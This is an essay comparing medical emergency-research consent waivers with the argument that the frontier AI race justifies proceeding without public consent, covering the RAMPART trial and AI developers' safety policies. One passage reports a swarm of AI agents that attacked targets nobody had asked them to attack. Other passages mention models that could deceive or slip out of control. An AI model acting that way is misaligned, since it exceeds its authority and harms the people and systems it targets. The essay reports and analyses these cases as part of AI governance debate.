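# Does the AI race justify proceeding without consent? A comparison with emergency research exceptions

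## What the emergency research exceptions allow and why they exist

An emergency research exception lets a medical study enrol people without their prior consent if the study meets set conditions. The United States adopted its main rule in 1996. The European Union has its own version, as does the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical principles for research on people. The typical case is a patient who has collapsed and needs treatment within minutes, before anyone could explain a study to them or find a relative to decide for them.

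People sometimes argue similarly about artificial intelligence. Companies and governments are competing over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Many of those involved accept that the work carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of harm on the scale of human extinction or the collapse of basic social order. Nobody has asked the people who would bear that risk whether they agree to it. One reply is that there is no time to ask, either because rivals will get there first unless a developer or country moves quickly (race urgency), or because the danger from AI is so pressing that the more careful developers cannot wait.

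People who make this reply usually don't mention the rules of medical research, so comparing their argument with those rules is largely a reconstruction. The comparison is moral and does not depend on whether releasing an AI system legally counts as research on human subjects.

### Informed consent and the patients it left out

Informed consent is agreement from a person who can decide, has heard the risks and benefits, and is free to refuse. It became the central rule of research ethics after the Second World War, when judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi camps. The Nuremberg Code, which came out of that trial, opens with "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential."

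Fost (1998) argued in *Waived Consent for Emergency Research* that consent is neither necessary nor sufficient for responsible research in the United States. It is not sufficient because a committee, the institutional review board, must approve every study on human subjects before it starts, and the board can reject a badly designed or needlessly dangerous study even if patients would agree to take part. Nor is it necessary, because the law allows alternatives to the patient's own signature. The most familiar is consent from an authorized representative, a person with legal power to consent for someone who cannot.

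Emergency patients often cannot consent for themselves or have someone else consent for them. A person in cardiac arrest loses consciousness within seconds, and someone in the middle of a long convulsion cannot take in a question. A driver with a severe head injury may arrive at the hospital unidentified, with no known next of kin. The therapeutic window, the period in which a treatment must reach the patient to work, may close before the hospital can contact a relative.

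Excluding these patients from research protects them from experiments but still exposes them to untested treatments, because doctors have to treat them and will use whatever is customary. The American Medical Association notes in its code of ethics that emergency medicine often relies on standard treatments that nobody has properly evaluated in emergencies.

Fost cites R. W. Smithells's 1975 remark that a doctor needs permission to give a new drug to half of the patients, but not to give it to all of them. For example, investigators testing the barbiturate thiopental in comatose patients had to satisfy the research regulations to compare the drug with a placebo, though they could legally have given it to every patient without satisfying them.

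### From the 1993 halt to the 1996 rule

From about 1980, hospitals worked around the gap with "deferred consent". Doctors enrolled the patient at once and asked the family for consent afterwards, within 48 hours under the scheme that Fost and John Robertson described in 1980. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp objected to the name, and Fost later agreed that "waived consent" would have been more honest, because nobody had consented to the first dose.

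The arrangement ended in 1993, as Biros (2003) recounts in *Research Without Consent*. Biros was an emergency physician and the lead author of the statement that researchers later submitted to the government. The press had reported on experiments of the 1940s and 1950s in which government scientists exposed people to radiation without their knowledge. In April 1993 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shut down a trial of a resuscitation technique that had used deferred consent for more than a year. Then the review board at the University of Nebraska approved a trial of a drug for severe head injury, again with deferred consent as the fallback, and challenged the regulations as too restrictive. In August the federal office responsible for research subjects told institutions that all such research required advance consent from the patient or a representative, and that they must stop any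 study that did not obtain it.

Resuscitation research largely stopped for the next 39 months. It also became a political problem in March 1994, when the staff of Congressman Ron Wyden released a document titled "Human Guinea Pig Research in Emergency Rooms", which named two of the halted studies. Emergency physicians met Wyden's staff and came away with the understanding that a hearing due in May would focus less on individual researchers than on contradictions in the regulations.

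The physicians then formed a coalition and held a consensus conference in October 1994. They took the result to a public forum that the FDA and the National Institutes of Health held in January 1995. BioWorld reported on the forum. The coalition said in its paper that it believed the public "desires advances in acute emergency and critical care" and understands that these require research. Gary Ellis, who ran the office behind the 1993 order, answered that dying patients have rights too, and warned against "facile assumptions", since some experimental treatments turn out to be harmful. Twenty-six professional organisations eventually endorsed the consensus statement, which was published that April.

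A trial of whether cooling the body helps after severe head injury began before the rule took effect. In pilot studies, the investigators had tried to get consent from relatives, which badly skewed the sample. Many minority patients were left out because their families had no telephone and couldn't be reached in time. In July 1995 the Secretary of Health and Human Services, Donna Shalala, granted the trial an individual waiver, on the condition that the investigators first consult the community.

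The FDA published its proposal in September 1995 and received about 90 comments, 16 of which opposed waiving consent for anyone. Opponents cited the radiation experiments and Nazi Germany, and some said the agency was rushing under pressure from researchers. The legal scholar Jay Katz called the outcome "a fateful step". The agency replied to the comments at length in the preamble to the final rule, FDA's *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent Part II 61 FR 51498* (1996). The preamble remains the best guide to what each clause is for.

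The complaint about pressure had some merit. Biros describes letter-writing, telephone campaigns, meetings with legislative staff and a draft Senate bill held in reserve, and says that the coalition's recommendations served as the basis for the rule. But the rule also required patient protections that no earlier research regulation had, and by 2003 investigators had made little use of it. Some found it too cumbersome to be practical.

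### What 21 CFR 50.24 requires

The rule is 21 CFR 50.24 (title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.24), and its current wording is in eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*. The institutional review board makes the decision, and a licensed physician who takes no other part in the study must concur. The board must find and document that the study satisfies all seven numbered items. The first four are the conditions that justify proceeding without consent, and the other three, along with paragraph (b), are mostly safeguards for the people enrolled without it.

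Under (a)(1), the subjects must be in a life-threatening situation, the available treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and valid scientific evidence must be needed to determine whether the new treatment is safe and effective. The FDA counts a condition as life-threatening if death is likely unless something interrupts its course, even if death is not minutes away. This includes stroke and head injury. "Unsatisfactory" is probably the loosest word in the rule. The agency declined to define it and left the judgment to the boards, and a later trial of the blood substitute PolyHeme drew heavy criticism on this point.

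Item (a)(2) sets three conditions for showing that consent is not feasible. The subjects' medical condition must leave them unable to consent. The treatment must have to start before investigators could feasibly get consent from an authorized representative. And there must be no reasonable way to identify in advance the people who are likely to become eligible. The last requirement matters when, for example, surgeons know that a certain operation sometimes leads to a catastrophic complication, because they can ask patients for consent before the operation. In that case, according to the FDA, only patients who agreed may take part, which excludes those who never decided as well as those who refused.

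Item (a)(3) requires a prospect of direct benefit, meaning an evidence-based reason to expect that the treatment may help the people in the study and not only future patients or society. The subjects' situation must require intervention. Animal and other preclinical studies must support the hope of benefit. The risks must be reasonable given the patients' condition, the standard therapy and what is known about the new treatment. Some commenters told the FDA that this was a fiction, because research exists to produce knowledge and any benefit goes to society. The FDA disagreed, accepting that society gains too but calling this "not the basis for the exception". Investigators must be able to say honestly that the treatment is for the patient's good, at least in the sense that it is promising.

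The FDA relies on clinical equipoise to reconcile this with a trial in which half of the patients, chosen at random, do not get the new treatment. Clinical equipoise is real professional uncertainty, which exists when at least a reasonable minority of medical professionals think the experimental treatment would be as good as the standard one or better. While that uncertainty lasts, a patient who receives standard care is "no worse off than if there had been no clinical investigation", and one who receives the new treatment has a chance of a better outcome.

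Finally, (a)(4) requires that the study could not practicably be carried out without the waiver. One commenter thought this inconsistent: if taking part is good for patients, those who cannot consent should not be excluded merely because investigators could enroll enough people who can. The FDA replied that nobody has a right to enter a trial, that consent from the patient is better than consent from a representative, which is better than no consent, and that the exception should be "rare and narrow". The agency said a trial limited to consenting subjects could be impracticable if, for example, it would make the science biased or less rigorous, or unduly delay the research. Delay therefore counts under the rule, but only as one consideration within one condition, and the study must also meet all the other conditions.

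The safeguards begin in (a)(5), which requires investigators to define the length of the therapeutic window from scientific evidence, commit to trying to reach each patient's authorized representative within it, ask for consent if they succeed, and report their efforts to the board. Item (a)(6) requires them to have an approved consent form and procedure ready for when there is time to use them. Item (a)(7) adds protections for the group as a whole. It requires community consultation, which means discussing the planned study with representatives of the communities its subjects will come from, and public disclosure of the plans and risks beforehand and the results afterwards. It also requires an independent data monitoring committee, which oversees the trial and can recommend stopping it. If no representative is available, the investigators must try to reach a family member, who may lack the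 legal power to consent but can still object.

Paragraph (b) requires someone to tell the patient, at the earliest feasible opportunity, that the patient is in a study and may leave it at any time without penalty. If the patient is still incapacitated, a representative or relative must be told instead. If the patient has died, someone must still tell the family about the study.

The exception applies only if every condition is met, regardless of the safeguards in place. The FDA gives examples of this. A patient in a long-term coma cannot consent and may be gravely ill, but nothing has to be done before a representative arrives, so the exception does not apply. If a daughter with legal authority is in the corridor, the doctors have to ask her. Even if there is time for only a few sentences about risks and benefits, investigators must use that time, and an objection based on what they say keeps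 the patient out of the study.

### A worked case: RAMPART

RAMPART, the Rapid Anticonvulsant Medication Prior to Arrival Trial, took place under this rule. It concerned status epilepticus, a seizure that lasts more than about five minutes or keeps returning before the patient wakes up. *The Midazolam RAMPART Study Medical Records Project* describes the condition as an emergency that can lead to permanent brain damage or death. Paramedics had two plausible treatments: injecting lorazepam into a vein or, more quickly, midazolam into a muscle. Every patient in the trial received one injection into a muscle and one into a vein, but only one contained an active drug, and the paramedics did not know which.

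Between June 2009 and January 2011, the RAMPART investigators enrolled 893 people, including children. They set out to show that midazolam was at most ten percentage points worse than lorazepam. *Lessons from the RAMPART study* (Silbergleit, Lowenstein and colleagues, 2013) reported that seizures had stopped before arrival at the hospital, without a rescue drug, in 73.4% of the midazolam group and 63.4% of the lorazepam group. Fewer patients in the midazolam group were admitted to hospital.

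The trial plainly involved a life-threatening situation. It is less obvious that the existing treatment was "unsatisfactory", because lorazepam works. Alldredge and colleagues showed in 2001 that when paramedics gave it by vein, seizures had ended by arrival at the hospital in 59.1% of patients, against 21.1% on placebo. But lorazepam is difficult to use in an ambulance, because it does not keep long without refrigeration and paramedics must find a vein in a convulsing arm. Some ambulance services had already switched to midazolam without a proper trial to support the change. So the standard treatment was unsatisfactory in the place where patients needed it. That seems a fair reading of (a)(1), though not the strictest one.

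Item (a)(2) also took some judgment. Nobody can consent during a convulsion, and there was no time to look for a representative, since the median time to active treatment was 1.2 minutes for injection into muscle and 4.8 minutes for injection into a vein. But about two thirds of the subjects had a history of epilepsy, and some entered the trial more than once (893 people accounted for 1,023 enrolments). Investigators can find and talk to people with epilepsy, so they could perhaps have asked for consent beforehand. The best argument against this is that only a small fraction of those people would have a seizure this long, in front of a participating crew, during the nineteen months of the trial. The FDA had allowed for this in 1996, when it said that advance consent becomes problematic as the risk gets smaller and the population harder to identify.

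The trial met the remaining conditions more easily. Every patient received a drug from a family with a good record of stopping seizures, and randomization decided only which drug, so the prospect of direct benefit was about as strong as it gets in research. The trial could not practicably have been limited to people able to consent on the spot, because patients could not consent during the seizures it was studying.

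The safeguards took far more work than the treatment. Silbergleit, Biros and colleagues (2012), in *Implementation of the Exception From Informed Consent Regulations in a Large Multicenter*, counted 225 consultation activities with more than 23,000 participants, and 289 public disclosures. Forty-three review boards approved the protocol, and one municipal board declined, citing liability and other concerns. The investigators reported its decision to the FDA and the other boards, as the rule requires. An independent board monitored the data. Study teams told patients or their representatives about the trial as soon as they could, usually while the patient was still in the emergency department, and asked for consent to continue collecting data.

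The emergency excused the investigators only from asking the patient first. Although each patient's window was a matter of minutes, they applied to the FDA in April 2008, received approval in October, and enrolled their first patient in June 2009, fourteen months after applying.

### The rules elsewhere

In the United States, a second rule covers emergency research that the FDA does not regulate. UCSF's *Research in Emergency Settings*, a guide for the university's investigators, calls its provisions essentially identical to those of the FDA's rule, except that the second rule excludes pregnant women and prisoners, among others. The Department of Veterans Affairs does not permit these waivers, and the Department of Defense permits one only with its Secretary's approval. This waiver is different from the one under which the Department of Defense gave unapproved drugs to troops in the Gulf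 War.

The 2024 revision of the Declaration of Helsinki allows researchers to include people who are incapable of consenting only if the condition that causes the incapacity is a necessary characteristic of the group under study. A trial of treatments for cardiac arrest qualifies because cardiac arrest makes people both eligible and unconscious, whereas a trial of a blood-pressure drug that recruited unconscious people for convenience would not. Researchers must still seek consent from an authorized representative. They may proceed without it only if no representative is available, the research cannot wait, the protocol gives specific reasons for involving such people, and an ethics committee has approved the study. They must then seek consent to stay in the study as soon as possible. The Declaration's standard on benefit is somewhat looser than the American rule's, since it allows research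 on people who cannot consent if the research is likely to help them personally or if it carries only minimal risk and burden.

Article 35 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation resembles the American rule more closely. The emergency must come from a sudden life-threatening or otherwise serious medical condition, so a threat to an eye or a limb could qualify in Europe, though it would not in the United States. There must be scientific grounds to expect a direct and clinically relevant benefit to the patient. The investigator must certify that they know of no earlier objection from the patient. The trial must pose only minimal risk and burden compared with the standard treatment of the patient's condition.

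American researchers had wanted something like that last test. Before 1996, some review boards had read the old requirement of "minimal risk" to mean the risk a study added beyond ordinary care, and the coalition had proposed a standard of "appropriate incremental risk". The FDA rejected it, saying the phrase had no clearly different meaning and implied more precision than anyone usually has. American boards therefore ask whether the risks are reasonable given the patient's condition and the alternatives, while European authorities ask whether the trial adds more than minimal risk to what the patient already faced. RAMPART would probably pass under either approach. A treatment with a large possible benefit and a large added risk might pass in the United States but fail in Europe.

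### The reasons behind the exception

The FDA gave the most weight to the patient's benefit. It started from the Belmont Report, a statement of principles by a US national commission, which derives two duties from respect for persons. One is to treat people who can decide for themselves as autonomous. The other is to protect people whose autonomy is diminished, and how much protection they need depends on the risk of harm and the likelihood of benefit. An unconscious patient cannot exercise autonomy, so on this view the duty to protect becomes the main one, and a promising treatment can be part of that protection.

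The health lawyer George Annas objected that most people who arrive in an emergency room would not want a doctor to flip a coin; they would want the doctor to do what is best for them. This is a good objection to any trial in which the doctors already know what is best, but it is much weaker against RAMPART, where they did not know and where following custom would have meant giving some patients the less effective treatment indefinitely.

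Fair access is another reason, and the cooling trial shows why people took it seriously. If researchers may enrol only patients whose relatives can be reached, poorer patients lose their chance at the new treatment, and the results may not hold for them. But the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides health care to Native Americans, pointed out in its comments that while some missing representatives cannot be found, others would refuse, often because their community distrusts research. Waiving consent in the second case would do no justice to anybody. The FDA agreed and said it would not consider a rule permitting a waiver where people would refuse if asked.

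That reply relies on presumed wishes, the idea that most patients would agree if they could. *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) pooled surveys of 42,448 people that the organisers of 27 trials had submitted to the FDA. In these surveys, 73.0% approved of their own enrolment and 86.5% approved of including their community, but only 58.4% approved of enrolment without consent as a principle. Approval was lower in groups with more African American and male respondents, and the surveys under-represented both relative to their share of the patients in the trials. The presumption therefore probably holds for most people but not for a substantial minority, whose members are hard to identify once they are unconscious.

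For that minority, the FDA recommended ways of refusing in advance, such as a medical bracelet. RAMPART offered a tag with the words "RAMPART declined", and paramedics were not to enrol anyone who wore it. The investigators estimated that their publicity could have reached nearly 13 million people, and it led to 14 requests to opt out. Silbergleit and colleagues did not claim to know why there were so few. It may be that hardly anyone minded or had even heard about the trial.

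## The case that racing and looming danger justify going ahead

People who build frontier AI appeal to urgency, as emergency researchers do, but usually to explain why they are building a technology they think could end in catastrophe. Some argue that a rival will build it anyway, so holding back only gives the lead to somebody less careful. Others argue that dangerous AI is coming, and that careful people have to work at the frontier to study it, defend against it and influence policy.

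Many people hold both views, but they imply different strategies. If the worry is a rival, it matters who builds advanced AI first, whereas a developer that wants to study the danger and influence others may only need to stay close to the leaders.

### "Someone else will build it"

On its own, the claim that someone else will build the AI anyway shows at most that abstaining would prevent nothing, and only if the rival would finish just as soon without the extra competition. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this is a problem for his own firm. He argues that a leading company can pull the others towards better practices, but accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field.

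The argument justifies going ahead only if this developer would also be safer than whoever took its place. Anthropic claims that it would be in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks and the fullest written statement of the argument by a developer. The company imagines one developer pausing to put safety measures in place while the others carry on without strong ones. It says that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

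Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In the textbook example, overfishing, a boat that keeps fishing gains at everyone else's expense. This case is unusual because Anthropic claims that continuing to develop AI while others race is better for the world too. If so, even a developer with no interest in money would carry on.

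Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer stops, 8% if it continues, and 1% if everyone stops. Proponents of continuing can agree that everyone stopping would be best, but they argue that no single developer can bring that about and that 8% is better than 10%. However, if the careful developer's presence speeds up the race enough to raise the 8% to 11%, then by the same reasoning it should stop. Nobody can reliably measure these probabilities, so the decision depends heavily on the developer's own judgment of its effect on its rivals.

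In the national-security version of the argument, the rivals are authoritarian states. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He writes more bluntly in the later essay that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei now wants to slow the pace of development, and others, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, have used the same argument against his proposal.

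An authoritarian government might build a system that it controls perfectly and use it to dominate other countries. Evidence that a rival takes safety seriously would do almost nothing to ease this worry, though it would do a lot to ease the worry about carelessness.

### Why careful developers say they must be at the frontier

The second version starts from the idea that the size of the danger depends on what developers do. Amodei argues that whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. Whether people lose control of a model, he says, depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones.

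One careful company can't make the others careful, so Amodei's case depends on good practices spreading, a process he calls a "Race to the Top". Companies can adopt safety methods that others publish, and they have a reason to copy responsible practices because those practices attract talented staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice.

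That is one executive's account of his own company's recruiting, but some outside evidence supports it. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of its policy, it noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first, and that California, New York and the European Union had since begun to require such documents. The timing fits his account, though these companies and governments may have had their own reasons.

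The need to study the danger is the part of the case that most resembles medical research. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have revealed little about models that could. Studying today's models is far more informative. Similarly, emergency physicians can't find out whether a drug works in cardiac arrest by giving it to healthy volunteers. This argument supports having models powerful enough to study, but it gives much less support to building the next generation before anyone has finished studying the present one. Amodei himself uses it to argue for going more slowly.

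He does not accept that the Race to the Top means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. For now, he considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a dangerous weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors were doing.

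On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment. It gave three reasons, and competition was only part of the story:

- **Ambiguous thresholds.** The company had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a line, and often it couldn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to rule out a confident claim of safety but not enough to show that the danger was high. Longer laboratory studies also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
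- **Politics.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would move governments to act. Instead, policy shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had described a level of security that would protect a model against the most capable state hackers, and called it "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its future safeguards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have betrayed the purpose of the policy.

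The new policy has two lists. The first contains steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what others do, including keeping its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. The second contains steps Anthropic thinks the whole industry should take, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

The lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. The industry list requires a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use the model, or a stolen copy, to become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. In its own list, Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports on the results. Anthropic could do all of this and still be unable to make the argument the industry list requires.

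### What the policy says about competitors

Appendix A of the policy still contains a promise to delay, but it depends on what competitors do. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or whose contribution to research has plausibly doubled the rate of AI progress.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their level of safety, and will delay if it has to. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better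 safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, though it might not delay.

This leaves out the case that motivates the whole argument, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not committed to delay in that case, though it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to do so. In the current text, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't commit to pausing in them.

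The policy also covers cases where Anthropic argues that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already create, which it calls marginal risk analysis. In these cases, the company must publish a comparison with its competitors, an account of the benefits of continuing, and a description of what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to say so when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms.

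Marginal risk resembles the European test of how much risk a medical trial adds to standard treatment. But the medical baseline does not depend on other investigators running trials, while the baseline in AI consists largely of the risk from other developers, which each developer can treat as given. If five companies each add two percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, each can say that it adds only two points to an existing risk of eight percent. Together they have created a risk of ten percent, which none of them has had to justify in a report.

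Anthropic says in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, that the situation in which pausing alone would make the world less safe "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated its policy page on December 2. This doesn't mean that AI poses no serious danger yet, and Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors.

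Planning for an emergency is reasonable, and the RAMPART investigators had the FDA's approval eight months before they enrolled anyone. But their protocol let paramedics skip consent only when a patient was actually having a seizure, whereas Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise before the situation it feared had arisen. The company says it wanted to restructure the policy before its models reached the levels at which it might be unable to keep the old one. That is a good reason to add an exception to the promise, but a weaker reason to drop the promise for the period before the exception applies.

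More recently, two companies have held back without any binding agreement with their rivals, which also complicates the claim that one developer can't risk holding back. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this hurt its competitive position (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026, an AI-assisted summary of a company post). Stopping releases is a smaller step than stopping development, though, and a rising share price doesn't show that a company has kept its technical lead.

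### The equivalent clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, with evidence that they are.

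OpenAI's policy differs from Anthropic's mainly in what happens when nobody is sure what rivals are doing. OpenAI's policy keeps its safeguards in place until the company has confirmed that a rival has fallen short, while Anthropic's commitments to delay apply only once it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that its competitors are safe. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, so they are usually uncertain, and OpenAI's text is then the stricter of the two. It is also closer to the medical rule, which requires investigators to show that the exception applies before they use it.

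OpenAI's clause also has a weakness. If the other developer has poor safeguards, a company could keep its promise to be more protective with safeguards that are only slightly better. The requirement not to increase overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that requirement.

OpenAI may soon change the framework. In May, the company described it as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that a revision was under way, after a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, still used the framework to classify the company's Astra model, the first to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk.

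In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safety measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole. It also said that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Was the 2026 change justified?

Defenders of Anthropic's change say the old promise was never as firm as it looked. An Anthropic insider argues this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the announcement. According to the post, the company could always revise the policy and had always warned in its text that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. The insider concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

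In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz says that the new policy broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He describes flexibility as its basic design principle. A promise to pause is most useful when a company has a lot to lose by pausing, which is also when a flexible policy is most likely to let it continue.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, narrowly sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. It likes the new reports, though it notes that they still rely largely on the company's own account of itself. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, Anthropic would have helped bring about the situation it was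 preparing for.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether Anthropic would have paused under the old policy with competitors close behind. If so, the February 2026 change removed a real safeguard, but if not, it replaced a misleading document with some useful reports. Nobody outside the company is in a good position to know, and people inside it may not be either.

Other critics dispute the assumption that the race will continue whatever anyone does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology make money. He also observes that the company asking for a say over the pace of the race is currently winning it. Karpf doesn't refute the claim about a lone pause, since a single company can't pass a law, but he does show how much stronger the case for going ahead looks when the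 choice is treated as a single company's.

### The argument step by step

Developers don't usually present their reasoning as a case for acting without consent, so the table below reconstructs one by combining both versions of the argument. The right-hand column gives the part of the US emergency research rule, 21 CFR 50.24, that each step would have to satisfy.

| Step | Medical condition |
|---|---|
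| 1. Frontier AI will expose everyone to catastrophic risk, whatever this developer does. | The subjects are in a life-threatening situation. |
| 2. If this developer pauses alone, less careful ones will set the pace, and people will be in more danger. | The available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. |
| 3. With a careful developer at the frontier, people will be safer than they would otherwise be. | The treatment offers the subjects a prospect of direct benefit. |
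| 4. The developer must act soon, because delay is costly. | The therapeutic window is short. |
| 5. *Unstated:* when delay is costly, the developer may skip consent. | The subjects cannot consent, nobody can consent for them in time, the study is impracticable without a waiver, and safeguards are in place. |
| **So we may proceed without asking.** | **The review board may approve the study without prior consent.** |

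The developers argue at length for the first four steps, but their texts do not include the fifth. Anthropic's policy provides for informing the public, through published reports and efforts to raise awareness of the risks, but not for asking the public whether to go ahead. Amodei might well reject the conclusion as worded here, because he writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of slowing down. But that statement is about how the technology is used, and he has already concluded that halting its development would be undesirable.

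In medicine, harm from delay is never enough on its own to justify skipping consent. A patient having a heart attack may lose heart muscle with every minute, but if the patient is awake and able to decide, the investigators have to ask. An emergency trial may skip consent only if the patient also can't answer and nobody with authority can answer in time. The AI argument has no equivalent to this further condition.

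Defenders of going ahead could account for the missing consent in two ways. They could say that humanity is like an unconscious patient, because nobody could ask eight billion people before a less careful rival finished the work. Or they could say that consent isn't needed, since a developer who lowers the total risk is doing people a favour. The second reply is more ambitious, but it conflicts with the medical rules, which require a prospect of benefit and still require investigators to ask everyone who is able to answer.

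## The case that no one may impose the risk without agreement

Opponents of the race often start from the rule that people must ask before gambling with somebody else's life. The mathematician Olle Häggström illustrates this rule with a taxi ride in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). A passenger is travelling with two close relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to lift. The driver asks whether to try jumping the gap to save five minutes, and any sane passenger would say no, because there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car.

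Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. He sees three differences between them, and thinks that all three give Altman a stronger duty of restraint: nobody can reliably estimate the chance that a new model leads to disaster, Altman would be risking eight billion lives rather than four, and the driver at least asked the people he would put at risk, which Altman did not.

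The point about the number of lives is weaker than it looks, because the benefits also grow with the number of people. On a world scale, the driver's offer would be a 1% chance that everyone dies in return for saving each person five minutes, and an AI system could easily be worth more to people than that. Häggström could answer that extinction is worse than eight billion separate deaths because it also prevents all future generations from existing. But he considers that argument an impractical detour when people alive now are in danger.

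The driver's question is what matters for consent, and the duty to ask doesn't depend on the size of the benefit or on how things turn out. A driver who could save an hour, or get a sick passenger to hospital in time, would still have to ask. OpenAI released GPT-5 within days and no catastrophe followed, but that doesn't justify proceeding without consent, just as a safe landing wouldn't have justified the driver's failure to ask.

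The taxi analogy leaves out competition. A developer might say that the passengers will cross the bridge in somebody's taxi anyway, so they should go with the best driver. Häggström thinks "if we don't do it, then someone else will" explains the companies' behaviour but doesn't excuse it, and he likens it to always choosing the selfish option in a collective action problem. His objection works against a company that races for its own benefit, but less well against one that claims, as Anthropic does, to make everyone safer by taking part. Still, being the safest developer isn't a reason to proceed without asking people.

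### The veto problem

Häggström, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, admits that informed consent doesn't transfer easily from medicine to large engineering projects. If a patient refuses to join a trial, it can continue with other people. But nobody could opt out of the effects of a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), so respecting a single refusal would mean stopping the project for everyone. Häggström writes that technological progress would stop if everyone could veto every project that affected them. Without a veto, though, some people will bear the risk without agreeing to it. Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

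Defenders of the strict rule could limit the veto to risks of extinction. Bridges and airports could then go ahead as usual, because they don't threaten everybody's life. This avoids most of the paralysis, but not all of it. Suppose an asteroid were heading for Earth, and the only mission able to deflect it had a small chance of making matters worse. One person's refusal surely shouldn't stop the mission. Those who favor going ahead with AI think it is in roughly this position, because the danger exists whether or not the careful developer takes part.

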